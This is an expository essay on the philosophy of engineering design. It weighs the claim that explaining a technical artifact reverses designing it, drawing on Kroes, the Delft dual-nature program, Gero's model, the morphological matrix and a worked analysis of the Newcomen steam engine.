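# Explaining Technical Artifacts as the Reverse of Designing Them

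## What technical artifacts, functions, structures and designs are

A technical artifact is a physical object that people make or use as a means to an end, such as a screwdriver, a television set or a steam engine. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology have studied how engineers design such objects and how people explain them to others, and one idea from their work is that explaining an artifact is the reverse of designing it. On this view, a designer starts from what the object is for and arrives at a physical construction, while someone explaining it starts from the construction and arrives at what it is for. Judging this idea requires distinguishing function, behavior, structure and design, which people conflate in everyday speech.

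Not everything that people make counts as a technical artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* excludes byproducts and waste because nobody sets out to make them, and works of art because philosophers dispute whether artists intend them to serve a purpose. In *Reply to Critics*, the Delft philosophers Kroes and Meijers (2002) also exclude social creations such as laws, parliaments and stock markets. Their test is whether understanding the thing requires considering its material. This is true of a car engine, whereas a person can understand much of what money is while ignoring its chemistry.

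### Two natures and two descriptions

The central claim of the Delft work is that a technical artifact has a dual nature. Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, introduces this claim with a television set and a screwdriver. Each is a physical object with a particular makeup, and its behavior follows the laws of nature. Each also has a function, which is what the artifact is for. The television set produces moving pictures, and the screwdriver tightens and loosens screws. The function depends on people, since an object is a means to an end only within some context of human action. A technical artifact therefore requires both a physical object that can do the work and human purposes that make it more than a piece of matter.

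An artifact can be described in two ways, which correspond to its two natures. A structural description of a screwdriver might mention a steel rod of a certain length and hardness, flat at one end, with a wooden cylinder around the other. A physicist could check every item in this description, but nothing in it reveals that the object has anything to do with screws. (Even the word "handle" would reveal something about function, because a handle is for holding.) A functional description covers what the object is for but not what it consists of, which leaves the inside of the object a black box. In Kroes's example, a screwdriver is something, whatever it may be, to tighten and loosen screws.

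Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, argue that neither a physical nor a functional description of an artifact is complete on its own. People judge that an artifact performs its function well or badly, which the vocabulary of physics can't express. A functional description is incomplete because only a suitable physical structure can realize a function, and the description doesn't specify that structure. Artifacts also have chemical, cultural and aesthetic properties, but Kroes and Meijers count only two natures because they group all properties by whether they involve human intentions. Function, cultural meaning and beauty do, while physical, chemical and biological properties do not.

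This was the starting point of a research program, also called "The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts", which the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research financed. One line of the program dealt with how function relates to physical structure, the other with how it relates to the intentions of designers and users. Kroes and Meijers present the problem as a dilemma. If functions are features that objects have over and above their physical ones, someone has to explain how those features depend on what people think. If functions exist only in the heads of designers and users, it is mysterious how a function attaches to a particular physical object. Yet engineers relate function to structure every time they design something, so the program looked to engineering practice for an answer.

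### Structure, behavior and function in a doorbell

An electric door buzzer illustrates the differences. Its main parts are a push button, a source of current, a coil of wire that acts as an electromagnet, and a movable metal arm that touches a contact. The buzzer's structure is these parts, their materials and their arrangement, described without reference to purpose. *Function in Device Representation* (Chandrasekaran and Josephson, 2000), which aims for definitions precise enough for computers to reason with, counts a relation between parts as structural only if it stays the same while the device operates. The wiring between coil and contact is therefore structural, but the touching of arm and contact is not, because it starts and stops many times during a single ring. Chandrasekaran and Josephson grant that what counts as stable depends on what the modeler wants to study.

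Behavior is what the artifact physically does under given conditions, whether or not anyone wants it to. HowStuffWorks' *How Doorbells Work* describes the cycle that makes a buzzer sound. Closing the circuit magnetizes the coil, which pulls up the arm. The arm's movement breaks the circuit, so the coil loses its magnetism and the arm drops back, closing the circuit again. The cycle repeats for as long as someone presses the button, producing a buzz. The wire also warms up a little, the contact wears, and the battery runs down, and these effects are behavior just as much as the buzz is. Kroes's structural mode of description covers both behavior and structure, since either can be described without mentioning purposes.

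The function is harder to pin down, because there are two good answers to what a buzzer is for: it makes a sound, and it lets a visitor tell the person inside that someone is at the door. *A formal ontological perspective on the behaviors and functions of technical artifacts* (Borgo, Carrara and colleagues, 2009) uses this example to illustrate a distinction that Chandrasekaran and Josephson drew. Making a sound is a device-centric function, a behavior of the artifact itself that somebody has selected and intends. Letting the visitor announce himself is an environment-centric function, an intended effect of that behavior on the surroundings. The device-centric description reveals more about what is inside the artifact, since a flashing lamp could also announce a visitor but could not make a sound.

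In this account, making a sound is both a behavior of the buzzer and its function. It is a function because people want it. The philosopher David Baird had hoped to define an artifact's function without referring to what people want, as a reliable pairing of inputs with outputs, much like a function in mathematics. Kroes and Meijers object that every physical system reliably pairs inputs with outputs in any number of ways. The buzzer pairs a pressed button with a buzz, but also with a warm wire, and nothing in the physics makes the first pairing the one that matters. They conclude that Baird's notion belongs to the structural description of the artifact and leaves out any connection between what the artifact does and what people want from it.

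The same gap appears when we talk about norms. de Ridder (2006), in *Mechanistic artefact explanation*, points out that an artifact can have a proper function, which it is supposed to perform even when it fails to, but that from a physical point of view no behavior is more proper than another. Function still guides what people want to know about behavior. Someone who asks how a doorbell works wants to know how it buzzes, so a true account of why the wire gets warm would not answer the question.

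Engineers do not use these words in one agreed way. Borgo and colleagues compare several models of designing that have "function" and "behavior" in their names, and find different definitions in each. In the model of the design researcher John Gero, functions are typically the purposes of a design, but sometimes they are the results of the artifact's behavior. Another model, by Robert Stone and Kristin Wood, has no separate place for behavior and goes from customer needs through functions directly to physical solutions. Some have defended this looseness because it leaves room for creativity when engineers from different fields work together. But it causes problems when they have to share descriptions, for example in a database of components that a designer searches by function. It also causes problems for philosophy, because whether a function follows from a structure depends a good deal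 on whether "function" means the buzzing or the announcing of visitors.

### Is the thesis about artifacts or about beliefs?

The dual nature thesis has its critics. Vaccari (2011), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, accepts much of the Delft work as an account of how people think about artifacts, and denies that it amounts to an account of what artifacts are. The argument turns on a theory of function that two members of the program, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, developed. They ask when a person may ascribe a function to an object, and their answer refers to a use plan, which is a series of actions for reaching a goal with the object's help. Applied to the buzzer, the conditions run roughly as follows:

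- The person believes that the buzzer can make a sound when a visitor presses the button, and that this capacity is part of the reason why the plan succeeds when it does.
- The person can justify both beliefs.
- The designers of the plan selected the buzzer for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

Vaccari observes that the first two conditions concern beliefs and their justification, and reads the third as a claim about belief too, although it appears to concern the object. On this reading, the designers chose the buzzer because they believed it could make a sound, and its coil and arm enter the theory only as an external constraint on which beliefs a person can justify. If so, the duality is the old division between minds and things rather than one within the artifact, and the Delft philosophers have concentrated almost entirely on the mind.

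The argument is stronger against some versions of the theory than others. Vermaas later proposed a version whose first condition is that the object has the capacity ascribed to it. Vaccari replies that an ascribed capacity is never more than a belief. That reply seems too hasty, because a statement that the buzzer can make a sound is about the buzzer, even though it also expresses a belief.

Vaccari's other complaint, which does not depend on the details of this theory, is that materials do more than limit what designers intend. Text messaging began as a side capability of mobile phones that nobody had planned as an important technology. A study of furniture designers that Vaccari cites found them going back and forth between concept and material. An artifact may grow out of "a substance at hand" instead of a design in someone's mind. This bears directly on the idea that explanation reverses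 design, which requires design to go from function to structure.

Defenders of the dual nature thesis can answer Vaccari as Kroes and Meijers answered Carl Mitcham nine years earlier. Mitcham had suggested that the two natures of artifacts prolong the dualism of mind and body. Kroes and Meijers replied that their problem does not depend on whether functions ultimately reduce to physical properties. Even if they do, engineers will go on working with a physical and a functional conception of the same object, and someone has to show how the two fit together. Defenders can likewise say that the thesis concerns two descriptions that engineering cannot do without, whatever artifacts ultimately are.

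In the same text, Kroes and Meijers say that by "nature" they mean the fundamental character of artifacts, including its ontological side. A defender who replies by appealing only to descriptions has to give up that ambition or at least postpone it. Vaccari says this too, and would count it as a concession. But a theory of explanation loses little, because people explain artifacts by means of descriptions, and a gap between two kinds of description is a real difficulty for them even if there is no gap in the object. The reply doesn't address the complaint about materials, and answering that requires looking at how designers actually work.

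### Design as a description and as an activity

Kroes notes that the word "design" can refer to a rough sketch of how something might work, such as Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of an airplane. It can also refer to the description of a laboratory prototype, such as the first point-contact transistor at Bell Laboratories, which was still far from production, or to a set of drawings that specifies every part in detail. Kroes mostly uses the word in this last sense, for a description complete enough that someone could make the object from it. A design in this sense is a product, but the word also refers to the activity of developing such a description. In large firms, this activity typically begins with commercial requirements and a general statement of what the artifact should do and cost, and ends with technical specifications for the whole and for each part.

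The designer therefore starts that work with a black box that has a function, and ends with a structure to fill it. Kroes also concludes from this that a design must be more than a complete list of physical properties, because it has to give grounds for thinking that an object with those properties will do what the client wants. So a design contains, at least implicitly, an explanation of the artifact's function in terms of its structure, which Kroes calls a technological explanation. For example, the buzzer can announce visitors because its arm, when it moves, breaks the circuit that moves it. The term is easy to confuse with "functional explanation", which philosophers use for the opposite case, where the function accounts for the structure, as when we say that the human body has a heart in order to pump blood.

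The strength of the claim depends on the phrase "at least implicitly". A workshop could build a working buzzer from drawings without anyone there knowing why it buzzes, so the explanation need not be written down in the product. The explanation is also not the only evidence that a design is sound, since firms build and test prototypes. The claim is most convincing before a prototype exists, when the designer has only a plan on paper and the explanation is what distinguishes a design from a guess. The explanation also creates the problem that occupied Kroes for the rest of the paper: a technological explanation starts from statements that don't mention purposes and is supposed to end with one that does.

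Jeroen de Ridder's doctoral dissertation for the Delft program, *Reconstructing Design, Explaining Artifacts* (2007), examined design and explanation as two settings in which people regularly connect function and structure. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people explain a board game to one another, takes two claims from it. The first, the reversal thesis, is that explaining a technical artifact is in a sense the reverse of designing it: designers work from an intended function to a physical structure, and explainers trace the design decisions backward from structure to function. The second, the movement criterion, is that the mark of expert understanding of an artifact is the ability to move flexibly between structure and function, rather than depth of knowledge about either.

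## How designers get from a function to a structure

The reversal thesis only makes sense if designing has a direction, and engineering textbooks teach that it does. In the systematic approach, engineers work in stages from an abstract statement of purpose toward a concrete object. *Dealing with the combinatorial explosion of the morphological matrix* (Motte and Bjärnemo, 2013) calls this approach the dominant model of the design process.

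Design begins with a need. For example, people inside a house don't notice when a visitor arrives. The designer turns this need into a required function, such as announcing a visitor, and treats the device as a black box that performs it. In *Concept Generation*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, Ullman advises listing all the energy, material and information that flow into and out of the box. The designer then breaks the function into simpler sub-functions until known components can perform them, a step called functional decomposition. (Engineers also decompose existing artifacts to explain how they work.) For each sub-function, the designer looks for working principles, which are physical ways of achieving it, and combines one for each sub-function into a concept for the whole device. The designer settles shapes, materials and dimensions and writes the detailed specification only after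 forming this concept. Finally, as Kroes describes it, engineers test a real prototype of what had existed only on paper to show that it performs its intended function.

Kroes adds that for a designer working alone, these phases are only a way of thinking about the work. In a large firm, managers also use them to divide and control it.

### A chart of options

Engineers often organize the search for combinations with a chart called a morphological matrix, which Fritz Zwicky introduced in the 1940s. Each row holds one sub-function and the possible solutions to it. Suppose that the designer has split the function of announcing a visitor into three sub-functions and found four solutions for each:

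| Sub-function | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the visitor | push button | pull handle | motion sensor | pressure mat |
| Carry the signal indoors | separate electric wire | radio | the house's mains wiring | taut cable |
| Alert the person inside | buzzer | bell and hammer | loudspeaker | flashing lamp |

A design takes one solution from each row, so with f sub-functions and nᵢ solutions for the i-th, the number of possible designs is c = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_f. Here that is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. These include the ordinary door buzzer (push button, wire, buzzer) and an old-fashioned bell on a cable.

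Some of these combinations would not work because the taut cable transmits only a pull. A motion sensor cannot operate the cable, and the cable cannot power a buzzer, a loudspeaker or a lamp. Of the 16 combinations that include the cable, only the three in which a button, handle or mat tugs it to ring the bell would work. Removing the other 13 leaves 51 designs.

Finding the bad combinations meant comparing every option with every option in the other rows, 48 comparisons in all. Textbooks often recommend this check, but Motte and Bjärnemo found it the least efficient of the methods they examined for shortening the list. It can also eliminate good ideas, because an extra part may make two incompatible options work together. For example, a switch at the indoor end of the cable would let the cable turn on a lamp.

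The number of combinations grows quickly. A sample chart in *An Ontological Basis for Design Methods* (Kannengiesser, 2009) has five functions with four solutions each, which makes 1,024 combinations. Motte and Bjärnemo conclude that designers working by hand should not try to examine every combination, since a reasonably large selection already has a good chance of including a good concept. Even an exhaustive search of the chart would not cover every possible design, because the chart contains only solutions that fit the way the designer divided the function. If the required function had been to make a sound, the lamp would never have appeared on the chart.

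The chart also treats sub-functions as independent and assumes that each solution performs only one. Motte and Bjärnemo cite Ullman's warning that this is generally wrong. The cable, for example, carries the signal and also supplies the energy that rings the bell.

### Does form follow function?

Ullman presents the whole procedure as applying a simple philosophy, "Structure, or form, follows function." Kroes distinguishes a temporal reading of this principle from a logical one and rejects both.

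On the temporal reading, designers first fix the function and the requirements, then work out the structure. Kroes objects that design is seldom this linear. Designers find they can't meet all the requirements at once, so they go back and change some, and function and form "often crystallize together".

Motte and Bjärnemo use an example from the engineer Franke to show how a structure can create new functions. An engineer has to raise the pressure of the water going into a boiler and chooses a certain type of centrifugal pump. The pump's shaft needs a seal. The seal needs protection from heat, so the engineer adds a cooling system, which then needs to be controlled. Analyzing the function "increase the pressure" could not have revealed the sub-function of sealing a shaft, because that sub-function exists only once someone has chosen a pump with such a shaft.

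*On Abduction in Design* (Kroll and Koskela, 2015) describes a similar back-and-forth in the design of a device to slow the fall of small sensors dropped from an aircraft. A soft parachute 150 millimeters across might not open, and its cords might tangle. A rigid pyramid avoided both problems but took up too much room when packed. An umbrella-like folding frame packed well, but its many moving parts made it unreliable and expensive. Each time, the designers discovered what to work on next by evaluating a structure they already had.

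Engineers also seem to find it unnatural to work out all the functions first. Motte and Bjärnemo report an experiment by Ekvall in which 24 engineers spent a week on 18 technical problems, using the chart and three other methods. The engineers gave the chart the lowest score for ease of learning, 2.46 out of 7 against 6.04 for brainstorming. The suggested reason was that they had to structure a whole problem before developing any solutions. Yet on the inventive problems, three expert judges gave the ideas from the chart the highest average score for usefulness, 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 1.42 for brainstorming. This is weak evidence because there were so few engineers and the difference was so small, but it suggests that thinking about functions first may be useful even if engineers wouldn't naturally work that way.

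Textbook authors know this. Ullman tells readers to repeat and reorder the steps of decomposition as needed, and complains that some companies begin designing with a concept for a product. Textbook authors can still offer the temporal principle as advice, because Kroes's objection doesn't apply to advice. But the reversal thesis requires a description of what designers do, or at least of how they could justify the result afterward.

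On the logical reading, the structure is a logical consequence of the function, and solving a design problem means finding the right deduction. The design theorist David Pye objected that requirements usually conflict, so "their logical outcome is an impossibility". Kroes agrees that the logical reading fails but faults Pye's logic. Any statement follows from contradictory premises, so conflicting requirements would imply every design rather than none. When the requirements are consistent, different designs can usually satisfy them. Kroes calls this the underdetermination of designs by requirements, after the underdetermination of theories by facts, where more than one theory fits the same observations.

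The 51 designs left on the chart all announce a visitor. If the client added that the device must be cheap and must work during a power cut, the list would get shorter, but not necessarily down to one design. An explainer who traces a buzzer back to the function of announcing visitors has therefore not yet explained why the device is a buzzer rather than one of the other designs.

### Design as abduction

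If designers don't deduce structures from functions, they must get there by some other kind of inference. Since the 1970s, when Lionel March made the suggestion, design theorists have often said that it is abduction. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used this word for inference to a hypothesis that would explain something already known. In design, the starting point is a result that somebody wants, and the hypothesis is an artifact that would yield it. (Archaeologists also reason abductively, but from an object they have found to a function it may have had.)

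Kroll and Koskela compare three patterns, where p is a cause and q is its result:

- Deduction: given "if p then q" and p, infer q.
- Explanatory abduction: given "if p then q" and q, infer that p may be the reason.
- Innovative abduction: given only q, infer first the rule "if p then q", and then p.

Explanatory abduction suits a repairer who finds a silent doorbell and already knows that a dead battery silences a doorbell. The design theorist Roozenburg argued that a designer usually starts with less information. In Roozenburg's example, someone who has never seen a kettle has to design one, given only the desired result, boiling water. The designer has to come up with the rule that water will boil if someone fills a metal hemisphere with an opening at the top and puts it on a burner. The kettle and the way to use it follow immediately from this rule.

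Kroll and Koskela think this leap is too big. Before choosing a metal hemisphere, a designer would think of heating a container from below so that heat passes through the bottom into the water. They therefore divide the inference into two innovative abductions, one from function to concept and another from concept to form. The concept is useful in practice because a designer who has it in mind can choose a material that conducts heat for the bottom and one that insulates for the sides.

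Another theorist, Dorst, had also proposed two steps but treated the step to the form as ordinary explanatory abduction. Kroll and Koskela reply that the rule linking a form to a working principle isn't given in advance either. They make an exception for very familiar problems, as when a structural engineer specifies an I-shaped beam without thinking about why that shape resists bending.

At the end of the paper, Kroll and Koskela raise doubts about the whole approach, including their own version. Philosophers introduced abduction to cover inferences that are neither deductive nor inductive, but induction has no agreed definition, so it is hard to say which inferences fall outside it. Theorists of design abduction have also inherited a fixation on syllogisms. Design is far more commonly described as a series of moves between means and ends, but hardly anyone has examined those moves for abduction.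 The kettle example is also invented. People had ceramic kettles before metal ones, and the metal kettle probably came about when somebody switched materials.

This last doubt matters most for the reversal thesis, because whoever made the first metal kettle started with a structure as well as a function. The account also doesn't explain how designers find the rule they lack at the outset, since the pattern of innovative abduction shows only where a rule is needed. Kroll and Koskela say that they touch only briefly on where ideas come from. Still, treating a design as a hypothesis explains why engineers have to test it.

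### Gero's model and the place of behavior

A test compares what an artifact does with what it ought to do, and John Gero built a model of designing around this comparison. Gero (1990), in *Design Prototypes*, argues that there is generally no direct route from function to structure. The exception is looking up a ready-made part in a catalog, which Gero does not regard as designing. Otherwise the designer has to go through behavior, which appears in the model twice. Expected behavior (Bₑ) is what the artifact must do to achieve its function, and actual behavior (Bₛ) is what the proposed structure would do. With F for function, S for structure and D for the design description, the activities are as follows:

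1. Formulation (F → Bₑ). The designer translates the function into expected behavior. If a window is to provide daylight, it has to transmit light.
2. Synthesis (Bₑ → S). The designer selects and combines elements, here the glazing and the frame, that should behave in this way.
3. Analysis (S → Bₛ). The designer derives the behavior of that structure, such as the amount of light that gets through.
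4. Evaluation (Bₑ ↔ Bₛ). The designer compares the two behaviors.
5. Reformulation. If the behaviors don't match and no change to the structure would help, the designer revises the expected behavior.
6. Production of the design description (S → D). The designer makes the drawings and notes from which others can build the window.

Reformulation can also happen when a structure unexpectedly does useful things that nobody asked for. The designer may then add these to the expected behavior and revise the function accordingly. The model's two founding papers had almost 4,500 citations by 2022, according to Gero's web page *design ontologies*.

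Gero also proposes that designers get their rules by generalizing from similar past cases. In doing so they form schemas, which Gero calls design prototypes, that hold functions, behaviors, structures and the relations between them. A designer who recalls a schema for its function also gets a structure, and vice versa. Clients sometimes specify a structure at the outset too. So although there is "no function in structure", as Gero puts it, experienced designers rarely think of one without the other.

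In the same paper, Gero calls design "the opposite of the traditional scientific explanation". Scientists start with a description of the world and how it behaves, and look for causes, whereas designers start with functions and produce descriptions of things that could achieve them. This seems close to the reversal thesis, but Gero's own model of design includes analysis, in which the designer, while still designing, reasons from structure to behavior just as an explainer would.

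### Rival methods of decomposition

Engineers define function in different ways, so they also decompose functions differently. In *Incommensurability and Rationality in Engineering Design* (van Eck, 2011), the philosopher Dingmar van Eck distinguishes several notions of function, using an electric screwdriver as an example. A behavior function is a conversion in which the energy going in equals the energy coming out, such as "converting electricity into torque and heat". An effect function is only the part of that conversion that people want, "producing torque". A purpose function is the final state that the designer intends, "having a rotational force down a shaft".

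One might expect engineers to choose among these notions according to the job at hand, and often they do. But van Eck found three published methods that use different notions for the same job, which is to design new artifacts of a familiar type from known links between functions and structures. Their developers want different things from a decomposition:

- Chakrabarti and Bligh want to be sure that the chosen components will be compatible. The heat from a motor might damage the wiring next to it, and a designer would miss this risk if the description mentioned only torque. They use behavior functions.
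- Kitamura and Mizoguchi want to keep descriptions of function free of the behavior underneath. They use effect functions.
- Deng wants each function to be achievable independently of the others. This is easiest to imagine with purpose functions.

Some of these demands conflict, and engineers have no shared standard for ranking them. The article compares this to Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which scientists can rationally prefer different theories because they value different qualities. On this view, engineers can reasonably keep all three methods, since each is good at what its developers care about.

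The methods conflict only over what makes a decomposition good. As van Eck argues in the doctoral thesis *Functional Decomposition* (2011), their content overlaps a good deal, and engineers can in principle relate or translate descriptions from one to another. "Producing light", for example, is part of what "converting electricity into light and heat" describes. The evidence comes from published methods, so it shows more about what their developers recommend than about what engineers do in practice. Even so, a finished screwdriver may have no single chain of sub-functions for an explainer to recover, since three competent designers could have divided its function in three different ways.

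### Starting from goals instead of functions

All these methods take a required function as given. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, object that design begins earlier, with users' goals, and that its main product is a use plan. They base their theory of function on this notion. Someone who wants dry hair needn't think about the function of a blow-dryer, but does need a series of actions that works: plug in the dryer, switch it on, move it around while rubbing the hair, switch it off and put it away.

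On Vermaas and Houkes's account, the designer first looks for a consistent and achievable version of the users' goal. The designer then comes to believe that users could reach it by following a plan that involves an artifact with a certain physical capacity. If no such artifact exists yet, the designer describes one, checks that the description fits the plan and returns to an earlier step if it doesn't. The designer then communicates the plan to users, through a manual, a demonstration or training, and finally observes whether they reach the goal. The function enters only in the middle, as the capacity that the designer expects to help the plan succeed. Vermaas and Houkes also use this to limit the number of functions. Spreading sawdust is not a function of a saw, because it does not help anyone reach the goal of sawing, and neither is proving the designer's skill, because that is not a goal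 of the use plan.

The account explains how people learn to use new artifacts, which the function-first view leaves out. The crew of a nuclear power station needs to know more than that it produces electricity and what its parts are. But the account also makes designing a very broad category. Vermaas and Houkes count anyone who develops a new use plan and communicates it to others as a designer, even if the artifact already exists. On this view, a parent who finds that the drone of a blow-dryer soothes a baby and passes the tip on is a designer, even though the parent hasn't altered the blow-dryer's structure.

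Vermaas and Houkes present their account as a reconstruction of what a rational designer would believe and do. They admit that it may fit civil engineering and software less well, because designers in those fields may focus on artifacts that perform given functions. They also leave the step from function to artifact to other theorists, so their objection adds to the usual picture of design without replacing it. But if they are right about where design starts, someone who explains a door buzzer by retracing its design would have to go beyond its function of making a sound and include the resident's goal of knowing when someone is at the door, and the plan in which the visitor presses the button and the resident listens for the buzz.

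## Whether an artifact's function can be derived from its structure

Many different devices can announce a visitor, so a function doesn't determine a single structure. The reversal thesis, however, depends on inferring function from structure. According to Kroes, philosophers who have asked whether anyone could deduce an artifact's function from a complete physical description have usually answered no.

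### What a complete physical description leaves out

In *Rules of Rightness*, a 1954 lecture, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi imagines someone who finds a machine and does not know what it is for. With an exact physical and chemical map of the machine, this person could predict every configuration its parts could take in any circumstances, but could not tell from the map whether a predicted event was the machine working properly or breaking down. The data become useful only once the investigator has guessed the machine's purpose and how it is supposed to achieve it.

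The map lacks the machine's operational principle, an account of how each part performs its function and how the parts together achieve the machine's purpose. Patents state such principles. A patent meant to cover every machine of a certain kind mentions materials and dimensions only where the principle depends on them. It also describes only how the machine should work. When a boiler bursts or a crankshaft snaps, an engineer can find the physical cause, such as strain or corrosion, but the event counts as a failure only when judged against the principle.

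The historian Walter Vincenti adopted the idea from Polanyi. According to Kroes, Vincenti held that the laws of physics help engineers analyze a propeller or a rivet once somebody has thought of its operational principle. The laws may even help somebody think of that principle, but they neither contain nor imply it.

Polanyi returned to the claim in his 1962 paper *Tacit Knowing*, using steam engines as the example. A court that knew their operational principles could decide whether an object was a steam engine, even if it had broken down. The paper also mentions a real dispute between Philips and another lamp manufacturer over whether their agreement about neon lights covered the newly invented sodium lamps. An important argument for excluding sodium lamps was that people use them for illumination, whereas neon lights are meant to be looked at.

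As part of his 1962 argument, Polanyi pointed out that the laws of physics and chemistry hold equally for all solids, so nobody could derive the shapes and arrangement of a machine's parts from them. This is true, but it proves less than he wanted. Nobody could derive a boulder's shape from these laws either, and someone with a complete description of a machine already knows the shapes of its parts.

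Agler, in *What Engineers Can Do but Physicists Can't*, distinguishes two other arguments in Polanyi's work. One is that engineers can build the same type of machine in many sizes and from many materials, so no single physical description fits every machine of that type. Tihamér Margitay objected that industrial standards define nuts and bolts by their dimensions and chemical composition. Agler considers the objection effective, although Polanyi could reply that nuts and bolts aren't machines, or that only some types of machine resist physical definition.

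Margitay's objection doesn't apply to the other argument, that the same physical arrangement could be several different machines, or none. Suppose that an object exactly like a clock came together by chance in a world without intelligent life. Physics would give no grounds for distinguishing it from a real clock, although nobody made it or uses it for anything. Agler takes Polanyi to conclude that engineers can tell us three things that physicists can't: whether an object is a machine, what it is for, and how it works. The claim about how it works is the doubtful one.

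### The Newcomen engine

The Newcomen engine was the first type of steam engine that people used in practice to drain mines, from about 1712. It has a great beam that rocks like a seesaw. A chain connects one end of the beam to a piston in a cylinder, and the rods of the mine pumps hang from the other end. The engine works in a cycle, which Kroes describes as follows:

1. A fire boils water in the boiler, and the steam takes up far more room than the water did.
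2. The operator opens the steam valve, and steam flows into the cylinder. The steam pushes the piston up, and the water in the pump pipes helps by weighing down the other end of the beam.
3. When the piston reaches the top, the operator closes the valve and injects cold water into the cylinder. The steam condenses and leaves a partial vacuum.
4. The atmosphere presses the piston down. The piston pulls down its end of the beam, so the other end goes up and lifts the pump rods.
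5. The operator opens the steam valve again.

The atmosphere presses with about one kilogram on every square centimeter. If the vacuum were perfect, the atmosphere would push down a piston 50 centimeters across with the weight of almost two tonnes.

Engineers understood this cycle early in the eighteenth century. Triewald in 1734 and Desaguliers in 1744 published descriptions that led all the way from the burning fuel to the raised water, even though Triewald thought that steam was moist air. Kroes sets out their explanation as three groups of premises and a conclusion:

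- **Physical phenomena:** Water expands greatly when it turns into steam, cooling steam in a closed vessel creates a vacuum, and the atmosphere exerts a force.
- **Design:** The engine has a boiler, a cylinder, a piston and a great beam. The piston can move up and down, and a chain connects it to the beam.
- **Actions:** Someone opens the steam valve, then closes it and injects cold water.
- **Conclusion:** The engine is a means to move the pump rods up and down, so its function is to drive pumps.

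The conclusion appears to follow from the premises. If it does, the explanation fits Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model, in which explaining something means deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts. It also refutes Polanyi, at least if "structure" covers the physical phenomena and the actions as well as the design. Kroes considers two objections to this reading and thinks only one succeeds.

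The unsuccessful objection is that the premises already contain functions. A piston is defined as something that encloses steam in a cylinder while remaining able to move, and "steam valve" and "steam pipe" also name parts by their functions. Kroes replies that an engineer could in principle do without these words. Using drawings and specifications, the engineer could describe the piston by its shape and other physical properties, and the opening of the valve as a change in the state of one part of the engine. The explanation would be much more complicated but would lead to the same conclusion.

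Kroes offers this only as a plausible assumption. One objection is that a description of one piston's exact shape and material applies only to that piston, while the original explanation applied to every Newcomen engine. But an engineer could keep the explanation general by describing the piston as a movable body that closes the cylinder tightly enough to hold steam. This describes the piston's behavior without mentioning a purpose, so Kroes seems right to set the objection aside.

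The successful objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They imply and explain the causal claim that the engine moves the pump rods up and down, but not the claim that this is the engine's *function*, which makes the engine a means to somebody's end. In the same way, the motion of the moon explains the tides, but the moon isn't there to produce them.

To show this, Kroes imagines connecting the beam to a flywheel, which turns a shaft that drives spinning machines. The engine now has a different function, although every premise about it is the same as before. If the deduction were valid, the same premises would imply both that the engine is for driving pumps and that it is for driving spinning machines.

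Replacing the pump rods with a flywheel is a physical change, but people don't usually count either as part of the engine, whose own output is just the rocking of the beam. Adding the pump or the flywheel to the premises would let us deduce further effects, such as rising water or a turning shaft, but not that any of these effects is the engine's function.

John Smeaton's steam engines are a similar case. He built engines to raise coal and to blow air into furnaces, but they worked indirectly, pumping water up to a reservoir from which it flowed onto a waterwheel that drove the machinery. An engine that powered a furnace's blowers could therefore go through the same motions as one that drained a flooded mine.

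Polanyi was right that physics can't reveal a machine's purpose, but he underestimated how well it can explain the machine's operation. A physicist with a complete description of a beam engine, its fire and the operator's actions could explain why the beam rocks, but would still not know what the rocking is for.

### Starting from the function

Since the path from structure to function seems to be a dead end, Kroes tries the other direction. If an engine is to drive pumps of a certain type, the construction of the pumps determines what motion the engine has to deliver. Engineers can write this down as a list of specifications in purely physical terms, and they do something similar in every design process. Kroes assumes for the sake of argument that this translation is a logical deduction. With F for the function and S₁ to Sₙ for the specified properties, it looks like this:

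F(x) → S₁(x), …, Sₙ(x)

Anyone who concludes that an object y has the function F because it has all of these properties commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. All dogs have four legs, but an animal with four legs need not be a dog. Similarly, an object that moves up and down in exactly the right way to drive pumps need not have the function of driving pumps.

Kroes represents the whole chain of reasoning with a diagram:

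structure → physical phenomenon ↔ list of specifications ← function

An engineer infers what the engine does from its structure and what it has to do from its function, then checks that the two match. Gero's model of designing likewise compares actual with expected behavior. Because both inferences end at behavior, the engineer has not deduced the function from the structure, or the structure from the function.

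Even the assumption Kroes makes for the sake of argument is too strong if F stands for a proper function. An engine with a cracked cylinder still has the function of driving pumps, although it no longer delivers the motion the pumps require. Its function implies at most that it *ought* to have the properties on the list.

### Turning causes into rules of action

Engineers nevertheless succeed in connecting structures with functions, and Kroes suggests that they do it by a practical step instead of a deduction. The step begins with a causal claim:

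X is the cause of Y.

If people are able to bring about X, they can turn this claim into a rule of action:

To realize Y, bring about X.

Putting the Newcomen engine in operation causes the pump rods to move up and down. This causal claim supports the rule that people who want to move the pump rods should put the engine in operation. The rule doesn't follow logically from the claim, but people can rely on it if they have good evidence for the claim and nothing interferes. For people who act on the rule, the engine is a means to an end, and Kroes concludes that this gives it the function of driving pumps. Its structure still matters, because the causal claim depends on the details of the design. Such a rule also requires that people be able to bring about the cause, which explains why the tides are not a function of the moon, since nobody can set the moon in motion.

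De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, objects that this solution allows far too many functions. If a Newcomen engine can tear things apart, it is rational for anyone who wants to tear things apart to use it for that purpose. An electric guitar is good for playing licks, but a guitarist can also use it to smash loudspeakers. Each of these capacities supports a rule of action, and nothing about the object itself determines which rule is the proper one.

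In Kroes's defense, he doesn't claim in the 1998 paper to identify proper functions. He says that an object has a function if people can use it as a means to an end within some context of action, and the rule of action does establish that. But as de Ridder notes, the rule then adds almost nothing, because the causal explanation had already shown that the engine could be used to move pump rods. So the gap that Kroes found between structure and function was already small if "function" means a possible use, and the rule doesn't close it if "function" means a proper function.

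### Malfunction and what an artifact ought to do

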